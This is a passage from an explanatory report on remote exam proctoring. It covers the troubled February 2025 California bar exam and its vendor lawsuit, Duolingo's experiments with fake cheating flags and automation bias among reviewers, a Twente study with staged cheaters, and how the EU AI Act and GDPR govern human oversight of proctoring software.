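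In England and Wales, students can take such complaints to an ombudsman. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Academic misconduct* (2023) describes a student whose log-in records showed that they finished an online exam in under four minutes. Other fast finishers admitted receiving information about the questions in advance, but, as in Amsterdam, their confessions did not settle the case. This student said they had prepared draft answers and adapted them. Investigators made the student take a mock exam on the spot and decided that the student had seen the questions beforehand. The ombudsman found the complaint justified, and the university had to apologise and pay £6,000 for "severe distress", according to EdCentral.

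### What a rise in reports can show

Universities count individual cases like these in their cheating statistics. Middle Tennessee State University introduced Examity at the start of the pandemic, and its reports of cheating rose by more than 79% between fall 2019 and spring 2021. Michael Baily, its director of academic integrity, told NPR that he did not believe more students had started cheating. He thought the proctoring systems had let the university find those who already were. His comments appear in Michigan Public's *Reports Of Cheating At Colleges Soar During The Pandemic*.

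Other specialists in the article were less sure. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who researches academic integrity at the University of California, San Diego, thought that cheating had probably increased because students had more temptation, opportunity and stress, and that faculty were probably also detecting more of it. The total can't distinguish more cheating from more detection. If 10% of students cheat and the university catches 10% of them, an increase in either figure to 18% would raise reports by about 79%.

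Reports also rose sharply at universities for reasons that had little to do with cameras. They more than tripled at Virginia Commonwealth University, where the conduct director blamed group chats in which students discussed exam questions. At the University of Georgia, they rose from 228 to more than 600 as some students used outside study sites for open-book exams. Middle Tennessee's increase is therefore too small to identify Examity as the cause.

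Baily's explanation also depends on the reports being correct, and the 79% figure counts reports whether or not they led to findings of misconduct. A report about one Middle Tennessee student, who asked a smart speaker for answers during an exam, would count the same as a report about a student who looked down to think.

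## Live proctors and the California bar exam of February 2025

Unlike the instructor in the Broward case, who watched the recording later, a live proctor could have asked the student to point her camera at the table. That might have settled the case in half a minute, and the proctor could have stopped the exam if there were notes on the table.

Finding enough live proctors is difficult. In February 2025, about 4,200 people took the California bar exam under proctors from ProctorU, by then trading as Meazure Learning. Many complained that their proctors did not know the rules, kept interrupting or handed them on to someone else.

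### Watching throughout, or joining after a flag

In full live proctoring, a proctor checks the test taker in and watches until the end, usually while monitoring several other test takers. In pop-in services, such as those of Proctorio and Honorlock, a proctor joins only after the software flags something.

A proctor who watches six people can give each of them an average of ten minutes' attention an hour, or five minutes if there are twelve. LSU Online lists live proctoring at $15 an exam, which has to cover the check-in, the software and the proctor's wages. If each proctor watched only one person, little of that would be left after an hour-long exam, so vendors have good reason to give each proctor several people or, like ProctorU, to hire where wages are low.

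Pop-ins can let one proctor cover more test takers. Suppose the software flags each test taker twice an hour and the proctor spends two minutes on each flag. One proctor could then cover 15 people, as long as the flags never overlapped. But no one would be watching the test takers the software did not flag.

False flags also harm honest students more under live proctoring, because each pop-in interrupts an exam. At the hypothetical university from earlier, proctors who responded to every flagged session would interrupt 190 honest students to reach 30 who were cheating. A two-minute conversation takes up 3% of the time for a one-hour essay, and the student may need more than those two minutes to recover her train of thought.

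Some interruptions help the test taker. A proctor who tells a bar applicant to move back into the camera's view interrupts her for a few seconds but may save her from a zero for the session.

### Why the State Bar chose live proctoring

After the remote bar exams of 2020 and 2021, the State Bar's staff had to review thousands of recordings. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the chief of admissions found that the technology was inadequate to ensure the exam's integrity, and the State Bar was unwilling to use it again. At a 2023 forum, people with an interest in the exam had suggested live remote proctoring as a secure option.

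The State Bar returned to remote testing mainly to save money. The cost of halls and proctors had risen, and it estimated that two exams a year would cost $8.4 million in person but $4.4 million if applicants could choose between home and a test centre. The February exam alone ended up costing $5.1 million.

The State Bar had previously overseen the hiring and training of its proctors, but it now left both to Meazure Learning. The company told the examiners' committee that it had thousands of proctors available and had administered 25,000 exams over two days without problems. Its contract required it to train proctors in exam security, the State Bar's conduct rules, permitted items and basic customer service. The State Bar's fact sheet *February 2025 California Bar Exam*, published after the exam, adds implicit bias to these topics.

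### Warnings in November and January

The State Bar had two chances to see the proctors at work before the exam. In November 2024, about 4,000 people took a trial exam of 49 multiple-choice questions. Some reported that proctors had ended their exams early, misunderstood the rules or enforced them inconsistently. Others could not understand them because of background noise and language barriers, or waited up to three hours for a proctor.

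Meazure Learning blamed poor preparation by test takers, who had only two weeks to schedule the exam and get their computers ready. It said this had increased demand for support and slowed its responses. That could explain the long waits, but not why proctors misunderstood the rules.

The company proposed two remedies: better communication with test takers and a mock exam in which they would download the software and connect to a proctor. The mock exam took place in January 2025. One test taker reported that the proctor could not help with a technical problem and claimed to know nothing about the exam. Another had signed up to test remotely, but the proctor said that testing in a home office was not allowed, then signed off.

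These complaints show the risk of letting a proctor stop an exam. A live proctor who misunderstands a rule can prevent an applicant from taking the exam. If a reviewer makes the same mistake afterward, the applicant may be falsely accused, but she has at least finished the exam and can respond.

The State Bar raised the complaints with Meazure Learning, which said it would remind proctors of their job description. On February 5, less than three weeks before the exam, the State Bar sent the company a guide for proctors. The guide was only for those at in-person test centres, but 2,730 of the 4,231 people who took the exam took it remotely.

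### What applicants said about their proctors

After the exam, the State Bar of California surveyed the test takers and asked about proctors and technology separately. It filed the results with the state's Supreme Court in its *Appendix of Exhibits in Support of Request*. The ranges below cover the written and multiple-choice parts of the exam.

| Problem with a proctor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
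| Transferred between several proctors | 49–54% |
| Proctor seemed uninformed or untrained | 48–52% |
| Instructions unclear or hard to understand | 37–41% |
| Proctor took too long to respond | 37–40% |
| Proctor repeatedly interrupted | 33–36% |

About two-thirds of all test takers responded to the survey, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. But the California State Auditor counted around 1,000 respondents who reported significant problems with proctoring, which would be 24% of everyone who took the exam even if nobody else had problems. Some of the complaints concern in-person proctors, because the respondents included people at test centres.

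Between 28% and 31% of respondents also said that the policy on permitted items was enforced incorrectly or inconsistently, and 34–37% said the same about the policy on breaks. Eleven days before the exam, the State Bar admitted to "some confusion" over permitted items and posted a table to clarify the rules, so the proctors may not have been the only source of the inconsistency.

The survey did not cover the content of the interruptions. Bloomberg Law's opinion piece *The California Bar Owes Test Takers More Than a Free Retake* describes pop-up chats telling people to sit up, move back or scoot closer to their computers. In Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025), test taker Andrea Lynch recounts constant disruptions from proctors as well as computer crashes. Proctors may have sent some of these messages to keep applicants' faces in the camera's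 view, as the conduct rules required, but an applicant told both to move back and to move closer would have had reason to doubt that the proctor knew the rule.

### Separating the proctors from the software

The software did more damage than the proctors. Among respondents, 61% said that technical problems had significantly interfered with their performance, compared with 38% for problems with proctors. More than half reported crashes. During the written part, 79% had a delay before their typing appeared on screen, and 75% could not copy and paste. The State Bar later adjusted the scoring, which raised the pass rate from about 36% to 65%, but the adjustments covered technical and administrative problems together, so they don't measure the harm done by proctors.

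The software probably also made the proctoring worse. In its *2025 February Bar Exam Notices* (2025), the State Bar of California told remote applicants who lost their connection to log back in by the same steps they had used at the start, which included waiting for a proctor. If the software crashed once for half of the 2,730 remote test takers, the company would have had to make 1,365 more connections than it had planned for, an increase of 50%. One test taker said he had to start the exam more than 30 times. Many of the transfers between proctors may have been reconnections after a crash.

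Laura Perjanik's case combined the two problems. According to a lawsuit described in the California State Senate's *In The News*, she could not open the first essay until four hours after her start time because the software kept crashing. The proctors sent her to technical support, which sent her back to them. Better software would have prevented the delay, but a proctor who knew whom to call could have shortened it. The official procedure gave proctors five minutes to solve a technical problem before passing it to a technician.

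Proctors seemed not to know the rules, and the crashes do not explain that. Applicants had made the same complaint in November and again in January. According to the State Bar's fact sheet, some proctors in February could not answer basic questions, gave conflicting information or were rude.

### Enough proctors at the same hour

A bar exam is unusually hard to staff because everyone takes it on the same two days. Remote applicants were due to start between 7 and 11 a.m. If each proctor watched six of them, Meazure Learning needed 455 proctors once everyone had started, about a third of the 1,300 it had in 2022. It also needed staff for check-ins and any university exams that day. The company said it had far more proctors than this, but they had to be free on a Tuesday morning in February and trained in the State Bar's rules.

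There were signs of a shortage before the exam. That week, Meazure Learning offered some remote applicants a different start time because of peak demand, so they could connect with a proctor faster. Four days before the exam, the State Bar and the company amended their contract to raise the expected number of test takers and add an hour to the window for starting online. Spreading out the starts was sensible but came late, and between 45% and 49% of survey respondents still said their exam began significantly later than scheduled.

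A vendor can also reduce the peak by having software check people in, as Meazure Learning already does in Record+. This would remove the queue for a proctor, but the applicant would have nobody to ask whether she may keep her earplugs.

An AI model could take over more of the proctor's initial review by processing the session video and writing a summary for a human reviewer. A summary that gave times and plain descriptions, such as "looked left for eight seconds", would be easier to check than a suspicion score. One that said "appears to be reading notes" would give the reviewer an interpretation before she had seen the video, which might make it harder for her to consider other explanations. She would also have to watch some of the unsummarised footage to learn what the model had left out.

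### What happened to suspected violations

The State Auditor's account of the proctoring covers training, delays and the enforcement of rules. It does not give the number of suspected violations or describe how the State Bar reviewed them. The February exam is therefore good evidence about whether a company can supply enough trained proctors for a large exam on a fixed date, but it shows little about how well proctors judge suspicious behaviour. Proctors who do not know what is permitted will presumably report some innocent people, but nobody has published a figure to compare with the 432 notices of October 2020.

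The records needed for such a count existed. The contract required Meazure Learning to report irregularities within one business day, and the company kept videos of test takers, proctors' comments, and chats between test takers and proctors. The chats could help an accused applicant. If one proctor allowed an item and the next reported it as a violation, the chat might show that the applicant had permission, whereas a reviewer without it would see only a prohibited item on a desk.

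### The lawsuit and the settlement

On May 5, 2025, the State Bar of California sued Meazure Learning for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. The State Bar said the company had promised to handle up to 25,000 test takers at once and to respond to problems in about a minute on average. According to the University of San Diego's *California State Bar Files Lawsuit Against ProctorU for February Bar Exam Failures* (2025), the fraud claim alleges that the company concealed limits on its capacity for remote exams.

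In March 2026, the State Bar of California expanded the complaint, using internal messages it had obtained from the company. Daily Journal's *Bar exam vendor renews challenge to fraud claims* (2026) reports new allegations that Meazure Learning had struggled to secure enough remote proctors and had known its platform was "fragile and likely to fail". The company replied that this was a contract dispute and that the State Bar was trying to shift blame for its own mismanagement. It described its earlier statements about remote proctoring capacity as "puffing or statements of opinion", which are legally too vague to count as fraud.

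The State Bar of California settled its suit against Meazure Learning before any court decided who was right. Under the settlement, which the State Bar announced in July 2026, the company would pay $5.25 million and waive an unpaid $1.36 million invoice. Daily Journal's *State Bar settles suit against Meazure Learning over exam snafu* (2026) reported that the company continued to deny any wrongdoing and said it had settled to avoid the expense and distraction of a long case. The State Bar agreed to drop the suit permanently within two business days of receiving the money, which was due within 45 days.

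The State Bar of California's *General Release and Settlement Agreement* required the company to give the State Bar the videos, proctors' comments and chats, then delete its own copies. Parts of the expanded complaint remain sealed, so outsiders cannot check the internal messages about the supply of proctors. The auditor did not examine or interview the company.

A customer needs capacity numbers in the contract if the vendor can call its statements about capacity puffery. The State Bar's fact sheet cites a requirement that the platform be available 99.982% of the time, but mentions no minimum number of proctors and no limit on how many people each could watch. The State Bar went back to in-person exams in July 2025 and has since adopted a rubric for assessing vendors. In the California State Auditor's summary, the rubric covers whether a vendor has enough technicians, support agents and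 subject matter experts, but does not mention proctors.

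## Trained reviewers shown false flags: the Duolingo English Test, 2025

In early 2025, researchers at Duolingo attached fake cheating flags to 170 exam recordings that reviewers had already cleared. The next reviewers, who were not told the flags were fake, upheld half of them. In July, after Duolingo had changed its written guidelines, the researchers repeated the experiment with new recordings, and reviewers upheld 29% of the fake flags.

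Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) report both experiments in *When Machines Mislead*. In most proctoring disputes, nobody can say for certain whether the accused student cheated. A few of Duolingo's test takers may also have cheated undetected, but the researchers had made up the flags, so they knew the flags were not evidence of cheating.

People take the Duolingo English Test at home, often to apply to universities. It lasts about an hour, and nobody watches live. Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025) write in the *Duolingo English Test Technical Manual* that reviewers with a background in applied linguistics or English teaching check every recording afterwards, using software that directs them to suspicious behaviour. The reviewers see the test taker and the screen, and a phone or tablet also films the computer and keyboard. Duolingo makes the software, employs or hires the reviewers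 and decides whether to certify the score, so it can't leave the checking to a customer.

### Why a reviewer can't see what the software found

The fake flags were for copy-typing, which means typing out text from another source, such as a chatbot's answer, instead of composing it. The test blocks pasting, so a cheat has to type the borrowed text. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes the software used to detect copy-typing. In one task, test takers have 30 seconds to read a question and five minutes to write an answer. The software logs each key press and release, then calculates how long the test taker held each key and how much time passed before the next one. It ignores which letters she typed, but distinguishes typing from deleting and moving the cursor. A model then uses this data to estimate whether she was composing or copying.

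To build the model, the researchers collected 12,000 copied answers and 126,000 clean ones, and set aside a fifth of them for the final test. When set to flag 1% of the clean answers, the model flagged 41% of the copied ones. It may catch a smaller share of answers from careful cheaters. An answer counted as copied only if reviewers had confirmed the cheating with video evidence and another program that detects AI-written text, so the sample excluded anyone who hid their notes well enough.

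The model's flags come without explanations. A reviewer can check a flag for a second person by looking around the room, but she can hardly tell by watching someone type whether the gaps between keystrokes were a few hundredths of a second too regular. Coghlan and colleagues worried about flags like this, which a reviewer can't check for herself. Duolingo tells its reviewers to look for some other sign of cheating.

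### Half of the fake flags upheld

For each experiment, Belzak and colleagues randomly chose 170 sessions in which the software had raised no copy-typing flag, reviewers had found no misconduct, and nobody had referred the session for a second look as a borderline case. The test takers already had their certified scores, which the experiment could not affect. The researchers then mixed the sessions into the reviewers' ordinary work.

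The first experiment ran from January 30 to February 13. At that time, Duolingo instructed reviewers to check the video for signs of copy-typing, including irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. On March 28, Duolingo removed irregular typing from the guidelines and added the presence of an external resource, such as notes or a phone. It also told reviewers not to uphold a flag if they saw no suspicious behaviour. The second experiment, from July 15 to 31, used these revised guidelines.

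Removing irregular typing was sensible because the software had already counted it, so a reviewer who upheld a typing flag because the typing looked odd was counting the same evidence twice.

Each reviewer judged several fake flags, so the researchers used a model that allows for some reviewers being stricter than others:

log-odds of rejecting a fake flag = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x* + *u*.

Here *x* is 0 under the old guidelines and 1 under the new ones, and *u* is the individual reviewer's tendency to reject flags. The estimate for *β*₁ was 0.88 (*p* = 0.001), so the odds of rejection rose by a factor of about 2.4. For a typical reviewer, the rejection rate rose from 50% to 71%.

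According to the paper's discussion, reviewers accepted "roughly one in three" fake flags. That is about right for July, but in the winter they accepted one in two.

The improvement suggests that reviewers upheld many of the winter flags on little more than the software's verdict and some typing that looked odd once they expected it to. This is close to pure automation bias. The 29% upheld in July are harder to explain. Either the reviewers ignored a plain instruction, or they saw something suspicious in footage that had not troubled the people who certified the score. The second is quite likely, because the revised guidelines still count irregular eye movements as evidence. A test taker's glance at the ceiling while she thinks of a word can therefore be used as "independent" evidence against her. Belzak and colleagues do not report which behaviour the reviewers cited, so it is harder to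 tell whether the guidelines need to demand stronger evidence or the reviewers need to follow the existing ones.

### What the before-and-after comparison can show

All three researchers work for Duolingo, which has an interest in showing that its review works and that its new guidelines fixed a problem. But the company also published an embarrassing result that few, if any, outsiders could have obtained, because the experiment required planting flags in the company's own review system.

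The main weakness is that five months passed between the experiments. The researchers used different sessions because the test's appearance had changed and because a familiar recording might have revealed the experiment to reviewers. The detector scored the two sets similarly, but other things could have changed, including the reviewers' experience. Naismith and colleagues describe monthly reports on each reviewer, retraining and weekly quizzes on changes to the process, any of which could have improved the July results. Belzak and colleagues do not mention the camera that films the keyboard, so it is unclear whether reviewers had that footage in both experiments. Giving half of the reviewers the new guidelines in the same month would have separated the guidelines' effect from that of other changes.

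The experiments also lacked a comparison group in which reviewers saw cleared sessions again without a flag. Earlier reviewers had passed all of these sessions, but some reviewers might still have found fault with a few of them. The flag's own effect is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the 50% rate at which reviewers upheld fake flags. It is unlikely to be much smaller, because a reviewer without a flag would have little reason to suspect copy-typing in half of a random selection of clean tests.

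The results also don't show how many people would have lost their scores. Naismith and colleagues write that at least two reviewers check each session independently, with a third level of review when necessary, and that test takers can appeal some invalid results within 72 hours. If a penalty required two reviewers to uphold the flag, and their mistakes were unrelated, the winter rate of 50% would fall to 25% and the July rate of 29% to about 8%. As in other layered reviews, though, their mistakes are probably related, so the true rates would be higher. It is also unclear how often a second person reviews a session. TOEFL Resources, a blog about English tests, reported from an online question-and-answer session with Duolingo that 90% of tests had one reviewer and about 10% had two. The company may have changed its practice since then. Duolingo now says that a human proctor reviews every session,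 but doesn't give the number of reviewers per session.

### From 1,000 false flags to 290

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 honest sessions for copy-typing. At the winter rate, reviewers would uphold about 500 of those 1,000 false flags. At the July rate, under the new guidelines, they would reject most of them but still uphold about 290.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the researchers placed the false flags on randomly chosen clean sessions, while the detector's real mistakes fall on sessions that resemble copy-typing. The average session in the experiment had a raw detector score of about −6.3, or around 0.2% on the model's scale from 0 to 100%, which indicates that copying was very unlikely. An honest person whom the software really flags might type in an unusually even rhythm and look away between sentences, so a reviewer would probably find her harder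 to clear.

Belzak and colleagues also looked at flags that the detector itself had raised before and after the guidelines changed. Reviewers rejected 9% of them before the change and 13% after. Nobody knows how many of these test takers had cheated, but the detector's published rates give a rough upper limit on the share of false flags that reviewers rejected. If 2% of test takers copy-type, 100,000 sessions would produce about 830 correct flags and 980 false ones. Rejecting 9% of these flags would mean rejecting about 163. Even if all of those rejections were correct, reviewers would have rejected only 17% of the false flags, compared with 50% in the experiment.

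| Share of test takers who copy-type | Share of genuine flags that are false | Most false flags reviewers could have rejected, old guidelines | Most they could have rejected, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | 17% | 24% |
| 5% | 31% | 29% | 41% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 73% |

The experiment's 50% and 71% results fit the genuine flags only if about one test taker in ten copy-types. If cheating is rarer than that, either the detector makes fewer mistakes in practice than its 1% rate implies, or reviewers are worse at catching its real mistakes than at catching fake ones. If reviewers are worse at catching real mistakes, the figures of 500 and 290 would be too low.

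The researchers describe the rise from 9% to 13% (*p* = 0.003) as a trade-off, in which reviewers who dismiss more false flags also dismiss more true ones, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the additional rejections were mistakes. The last row of the table shows how there could be no trade-off. If 18% of the genuine flags were false, and reviewers went from rejecting half of those to rejecting 71%, the overall rejection rate would rise from 9% to 13% without any more cheats getting through. At the other extreme, if all the additional rejections were of people who cheated, the new guidelines would let four more cheats go for every 100 flags. Even that might be acceptable, given that the guidelines would clear 21 more honest people out of every 100 falsely flagged.

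### Chinese test takers and the fake flags

The average hides a large difference between nationalities. Belzak and colleagues compared Chinese and Indian test takers with a "Western" group of Americans, Canadians and French.

| Test takers | Sessions, winter and July | Fake flags rejected, winter | Fake flags rejected, July | *p* for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 25 and 30 | 68% | 87% | 0.104 |
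| Chinese | 28 and 17 | 18% | 71% | 0.001 |
| Indian | 15 and 19 | 40% | 58% | 0.303 |

In the winter, reviewers upheld 82% of the fake flags on Chinese test takers and 32% of those on Westerners. The paper's abstract says that rejection rates "varied somewhat", which understates this highly significant gap (*p* < 0.001). The gap between Indians and Westerners was not quite significant (*p* = 0.088). By July, the rejection rate for Chinese test takers had risen so much that the remaining 16-point difference from Westerners was no longer significant (*p* = 0.187), but with 17 Chinese test takers the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The gap between Indians and Westerners stayed at almost 30 points and was now significant (*p* = 0.029).

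The paper's discussion section describes the rise in the rejection rate as significant for both Chinese and Western test takers, but the results section gives *p* = 0.104 for the Western group, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results section is presumably right, since it gives the number. With seven comparisons among such small groups, one or two could look significant by chance. The two strong results for Chinese test takers would remain significant after a strict correction for this, but the July result for Indian test takers would not.

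Belzak and colleagues suggest that reviewers were much readier to believe a fake flag on a Chinese test taker because the reviewers' nationalities didn't match those of the people they judged. Of the reviewers, 46% were from the Americas, 24% from Europe and only 13% from Asia. An earlier study supports this explanation. In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) found that reviewers were less likely to report violations by people of similar nationality to their own than by others. They found no such effect for gender or age.

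Reviewers may also have come to expect copy-typing from test takers in China after handling many genuine cases, which would still be unfair to the honest ones. Or the old guidelines may have been at fault, because someone who usually types Chinese might have a rhythm in English that looks irregular to an American reviewer. The Chinese rate did improve most after Duolingo removed irregular typing from the list. The experiment doesn't test any of these explanations.

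The nationality study also reported that decisions based on AI signals might be less prone to this bias than decisions based on human evaluation alone. This is in tension with the fake-flag finding, since reviewers took the fake flags for AI signals. Both findings could be true if a correct flag gives reviewers something definite to confirm, while a false one leaves them to interpret ordinary behaviour. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier thought their result needed more research.

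The detector has its own regional differences, which add to those of the reviewers. Niu and colleagues found that it correctly did not flag 99.77% of clean sessions from Northern America, 98.51% from Southern Asia and 97.21% from Eastern Asia. They considered these differences small, but the corresponding false flag rates are 0.23%, 1.49% and 2.79%, so an honest test taker in Eastern Asia was 12 times as likely to be flagged as one in Northern America. Some of the supposedly clean sessions may have involved undetected cheating, which would exaggerate the difference if such cheating was more common in some regions.

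Combining the two stages gives a rough estimate of the total effect. Among 100,000 honest test takers in Eastern Asia, the detector would flag 2,790, and reviewers would uphold about 2,290 of those flags at the winter rate for the Chinese group. Among the same number in Northern America, it would flag 230, and reviewers would uphold 74 at the winter rate for the Western group. At the July rates, under the new guidelines, reviewers would uphold about 810 flags in Eastern Asia, almost 1,500 fewer, and 30 in Northern America. Honest test takers in Eastern Asia would still be 27 times as likely as those in Northern America to have a false flag upheld. Region and nationality differ, and these figures share the weakness of the earlier calculation, but they show how two stages that each seem tolerable can combine badly.

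One remedy is to limit the detector's rate of false alarms separately for each group, as Fauss and Choi (2025) propose in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*. They work for ETS, whose TOEFL competes with Duolingo's test. A limit of 1% for every region would have reduced the flags on honest test takers in Eastern Asia by almost two-thirds. It would not address reviewers who believe the remaining flags more readily.

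### Strict and lenient reviewers

A test taker's chances also depend on which reviewer she gets. Belzak, Lockwood and Attali (2024), in *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High-Stakes Assessments*, found that some Duolingo reviewers were consistently lenient and others consistently strict. In a summary of the study, Duolingo described the variation as small to moderate, similar to that among emergency nurses judging how ill patients are.

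Reviewers agreed more often about plagiarism than about whether a test taker had looked away too much. One would expect this, since a reviewer can compare a plagiarised answer with its source but has nothing similar to check a glance against. Duolingo found the pattern encouraging because it suspends test takers for cheating but only withholds the score for excessive looking away. Withholding a score may still harm an applicant with a university deadline.

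The variation decreased over time. On one measure, it fell by more than half for looking away. Duolingo credited its monitoring, its retraining of reviewers whose decisions were unusual, and its automated tools. As an example of the tools' benefit, it said about 90% of reviewers agreed when the plagiarism detector identified plagiarism.

However, agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because reviewers who accepted every flag would also agree with the detector and with each other. In the winter experiment, reviewers could have agreed perfectly by upholding every fake flag. The 90% figure for plagiarism may well reflect good judgment, because the software shows reviewers the matching text. But Duolingo's training includes a calibration tool, described by Naismith and colleagues, that immediately shows reviewers what the majority decided about a session. If most reviewers upheld a false flag, this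 feedback would wrongly correct anyone who rejected it. Duolingo could reduce this risk by adding sessions with fake flags, where it knows the right answer.

The company could also have reviewers write down what they see before showing them the flag, similar to the blind review that ExamSoft described for bar exams. But reviewers would then have to look through more of the recording themselves.

### Software that searches without accusing

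Duolingo has built a tool that could make such searching faster. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* describes a model that estimates the direction of the test taker's gaze in each video frame. Each frame becomes a dot on a plot, and nearby dots represent similar directions. A reviewer who notices a suspicious look to the left can select that part of the plot, and the timeline highlights all the other moments when the test taker looked the same way.

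The reviewer decides what is suspicious and can use the tool to look for evidence for or against the student. At Broward, a reviewer could have used it to find the student's other downward glances and see whether they looked innocent. But the tool could also do harm, because a reviewer who has already decided that the student is cheating could jump from one leftward glance to the next and never see the ordinary behaviour in between.

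Eleven reviewers tried the tool on 300 sessions and then rated it in a survey. They said they were comfortable with it, found it easy to use and were confident that its information was correct. The survey did not measure whether they made better decisions, and their confidence would be a drawback if the tool was wrong. The researchers warn against using the plot alone to decide that someone looked away from the screen, because it shows the angle of the person's gaze, not the spot they were looking at.

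They planned to compare reviewers with the tool, reviewers without it, and the model alone. A panel of reviewers would judge every stretch of video that any of the three had flagged, and the majority view would count as correct. This would show which method raised the most false alarms, as judged by the panel, but would not identify glances that all three had missed. They had not yet run the comparison in 2024. By July 2025, Naismith and colleagues listed gaze tracking among the test's security measures.

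### Six planted cheaters at Twente

The fake flags tested whether reviewers would clear honest people, while an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested whether they would catch cheaters. For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues paid 30 computer science students to take a mock exam. Six cheated using methods they chose, five acted nervous but didn't cheat, and 19 behaved normally. Human reviewers caught one of the six cheaters, and Proctorio flagged none of them.

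Six staff members reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per recording. They did not know who had cheated, but they knew Proctorio's suspicion scores and used them to decide how closely to check each recording. They were supposed to watch the full recording if the score was above 30%, click on the peaks in the timeline if it was between 21% and 30%, and make only a spot check if it was lower. Under these rules, they should have watched the full recordings of three of the six cheaters. They caught one of those three and none of the others. They also suspected one of the 24 honest students.

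The student they caught was the only cheater with a suspicion level in the top fifth. She had a friend look up the answers and tell her over a voice call, and the software had locked her out several times when she tried to switch screens. The others used virtual machines (a second computer simulated in software), paper notes, phones or messages. Much of this was invisible because reviewers could not see below the students' chests, and the room videos were often blurred or left out the desk.

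Boredom also contributed. The reviewers reported that watching a whole recording made it hard to concentrate, and that everyone switched to clicking on the highlighted incidents. Recordings counted as fully watched may therefore have been watched only in part. The human results were also not independent of the software, because a low score made a reviewer less likely to watch the recording and so less likely to correct the software's mistake.

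Bergmans and colleagues made the reviewers' task unusually hard by asking computer science students to concentrate on technical tricks and letting the cheaters plan together. Ordinary students might be easier to catch, and might also be more nervous when their grades depended on the result. According to a Motherboard report excerpted at downes.ca, Proctorio responded by pointing out the study's shortcomings and citing three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines. The reviewers caught only one of the six cheaters, so their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

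Duolingo's experiments can't narrow that range because the researchers staged no cheating. Belzak and colleagues recommend that future studies include simulated or confirmed misconduct. A company could then mix sessions with staged cheating, honest sessions with fake flags and honest sessions without flags in one queue, and measure how many of each type its reviewers misjudge.

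## Laws that require a person to decide

Duolingo wrote its reviewers' instructions and could change them at any time, but two European Union laws limit how far an organisation can leave decisions about people to software. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for those who sell or use "high-risk" AI systems, including software that looks for cheating in exams. Those duties will apply to proctoring from December 2027.

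Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires anyone to watch a recording before accusing a student. The GDPR's test is whether a person had any real influence on the decision, and a reviewer who merely endorses a suspicion score probably fails it. The AI Act's test is less clear because most of it concerns how the vendor designs the product.

### Proctoring as a high-risk use

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" as high-risk, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Universities may still use these systems, but the systems must meet the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight.

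According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the entry covers software used during or after an exam, whether students take it in a hall or at home. This includes facial recognition, keystroke analysis and screen monitoring. The entry doesn't cover software that checks homework for plagiarism, because nobody supervises students while they write it.

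Under the draft, having a person make the decision doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Vendors usually defend their systems by saying that a person decides, but they can't avoid the high-risk category by telling customers to review the flags.

Systems with little influence on the outcome are exempt, such as those that do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. Ordinary proctoring software is unlikely to qualify. According to the European Commission, assigning a score or ranking to the data is likely to go beyond a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a specific case goes beyond preparation. Proctorio's Gradebook, which ranks a class by suspicion level, seems to meet neither condition. Duolingo's gaze tool is more likely to qualify, since it helps a reviewer search the video without rating anyone.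 But the draft treats connected components as one system if their joint output influences the decision, so the tool could lose the exemption when it is part of a package that also raises flags.

The draft exempts one kind of proctoring software. In its example, a human proctor notices a student looking away or typing as if she were copying, and uses an AI system to check the suspicion. The system flags the behaviour as consistent with cheating and highlights unusual keystrokes, and the proctor may then start a formal investigation. The Commission classes this as improving the result of a completed human activity.

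The order of events offers some protection, because the proctor forms a view before she sees the machine's report. But a proctor who already suspects a student is especially prone to confirmation bias, and she can't check a keystroke pattern by watching the video. Her work is also hardly complete if all she has is a suspicion. The machine's report could turn that suspicion into a formal case, although under another part of the draft an "improvement" should not change anyone's legal position. The exemption is unavailable to any system that profiles people, and the draft's definition of profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's behaviour. A report on whether a student's typing suggests cheating very likely meets that definition.

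The example may matter less than it seems, because the guidelines are not binding. The general principles part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some of the exams in the earlier cases would probably fall outside the entry. It covers tests "in the context of or within" educational and vocational training institutions, and a body like the State Bar of California may not be one. A company runs the Duolingo English Test, but universities use it to choose students, and a separate entry covers systems that determine admission. An applicant to a profession could therefore have less protection than a student taking a midterm, despite having more to lose.

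### What the overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides responsibility between the "provider", here the proctoring vendor, and the "deployer", here the university. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The vendor must also supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation.

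Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual in a statute. The system must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Awareness alone is weak protection, since Skitka's students often followed an aid that they knew could be wrong. Duolingo's reviewers seem to have improved after the company told them what evidence to look for, a more specific instruction than a warning about bias.

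A vendor could argue that it meets the awareness requirement by printing "Flags aren't cheating" at the top of each report. A regulator might reply that nobody can effectively oversee a system that shows the student's name beside a red percentage before any video. Fake flags like Duolingo's can provide evidence by measuring how often reviewers using a given product accept false output, but Article 14 sets no acceptable rate.

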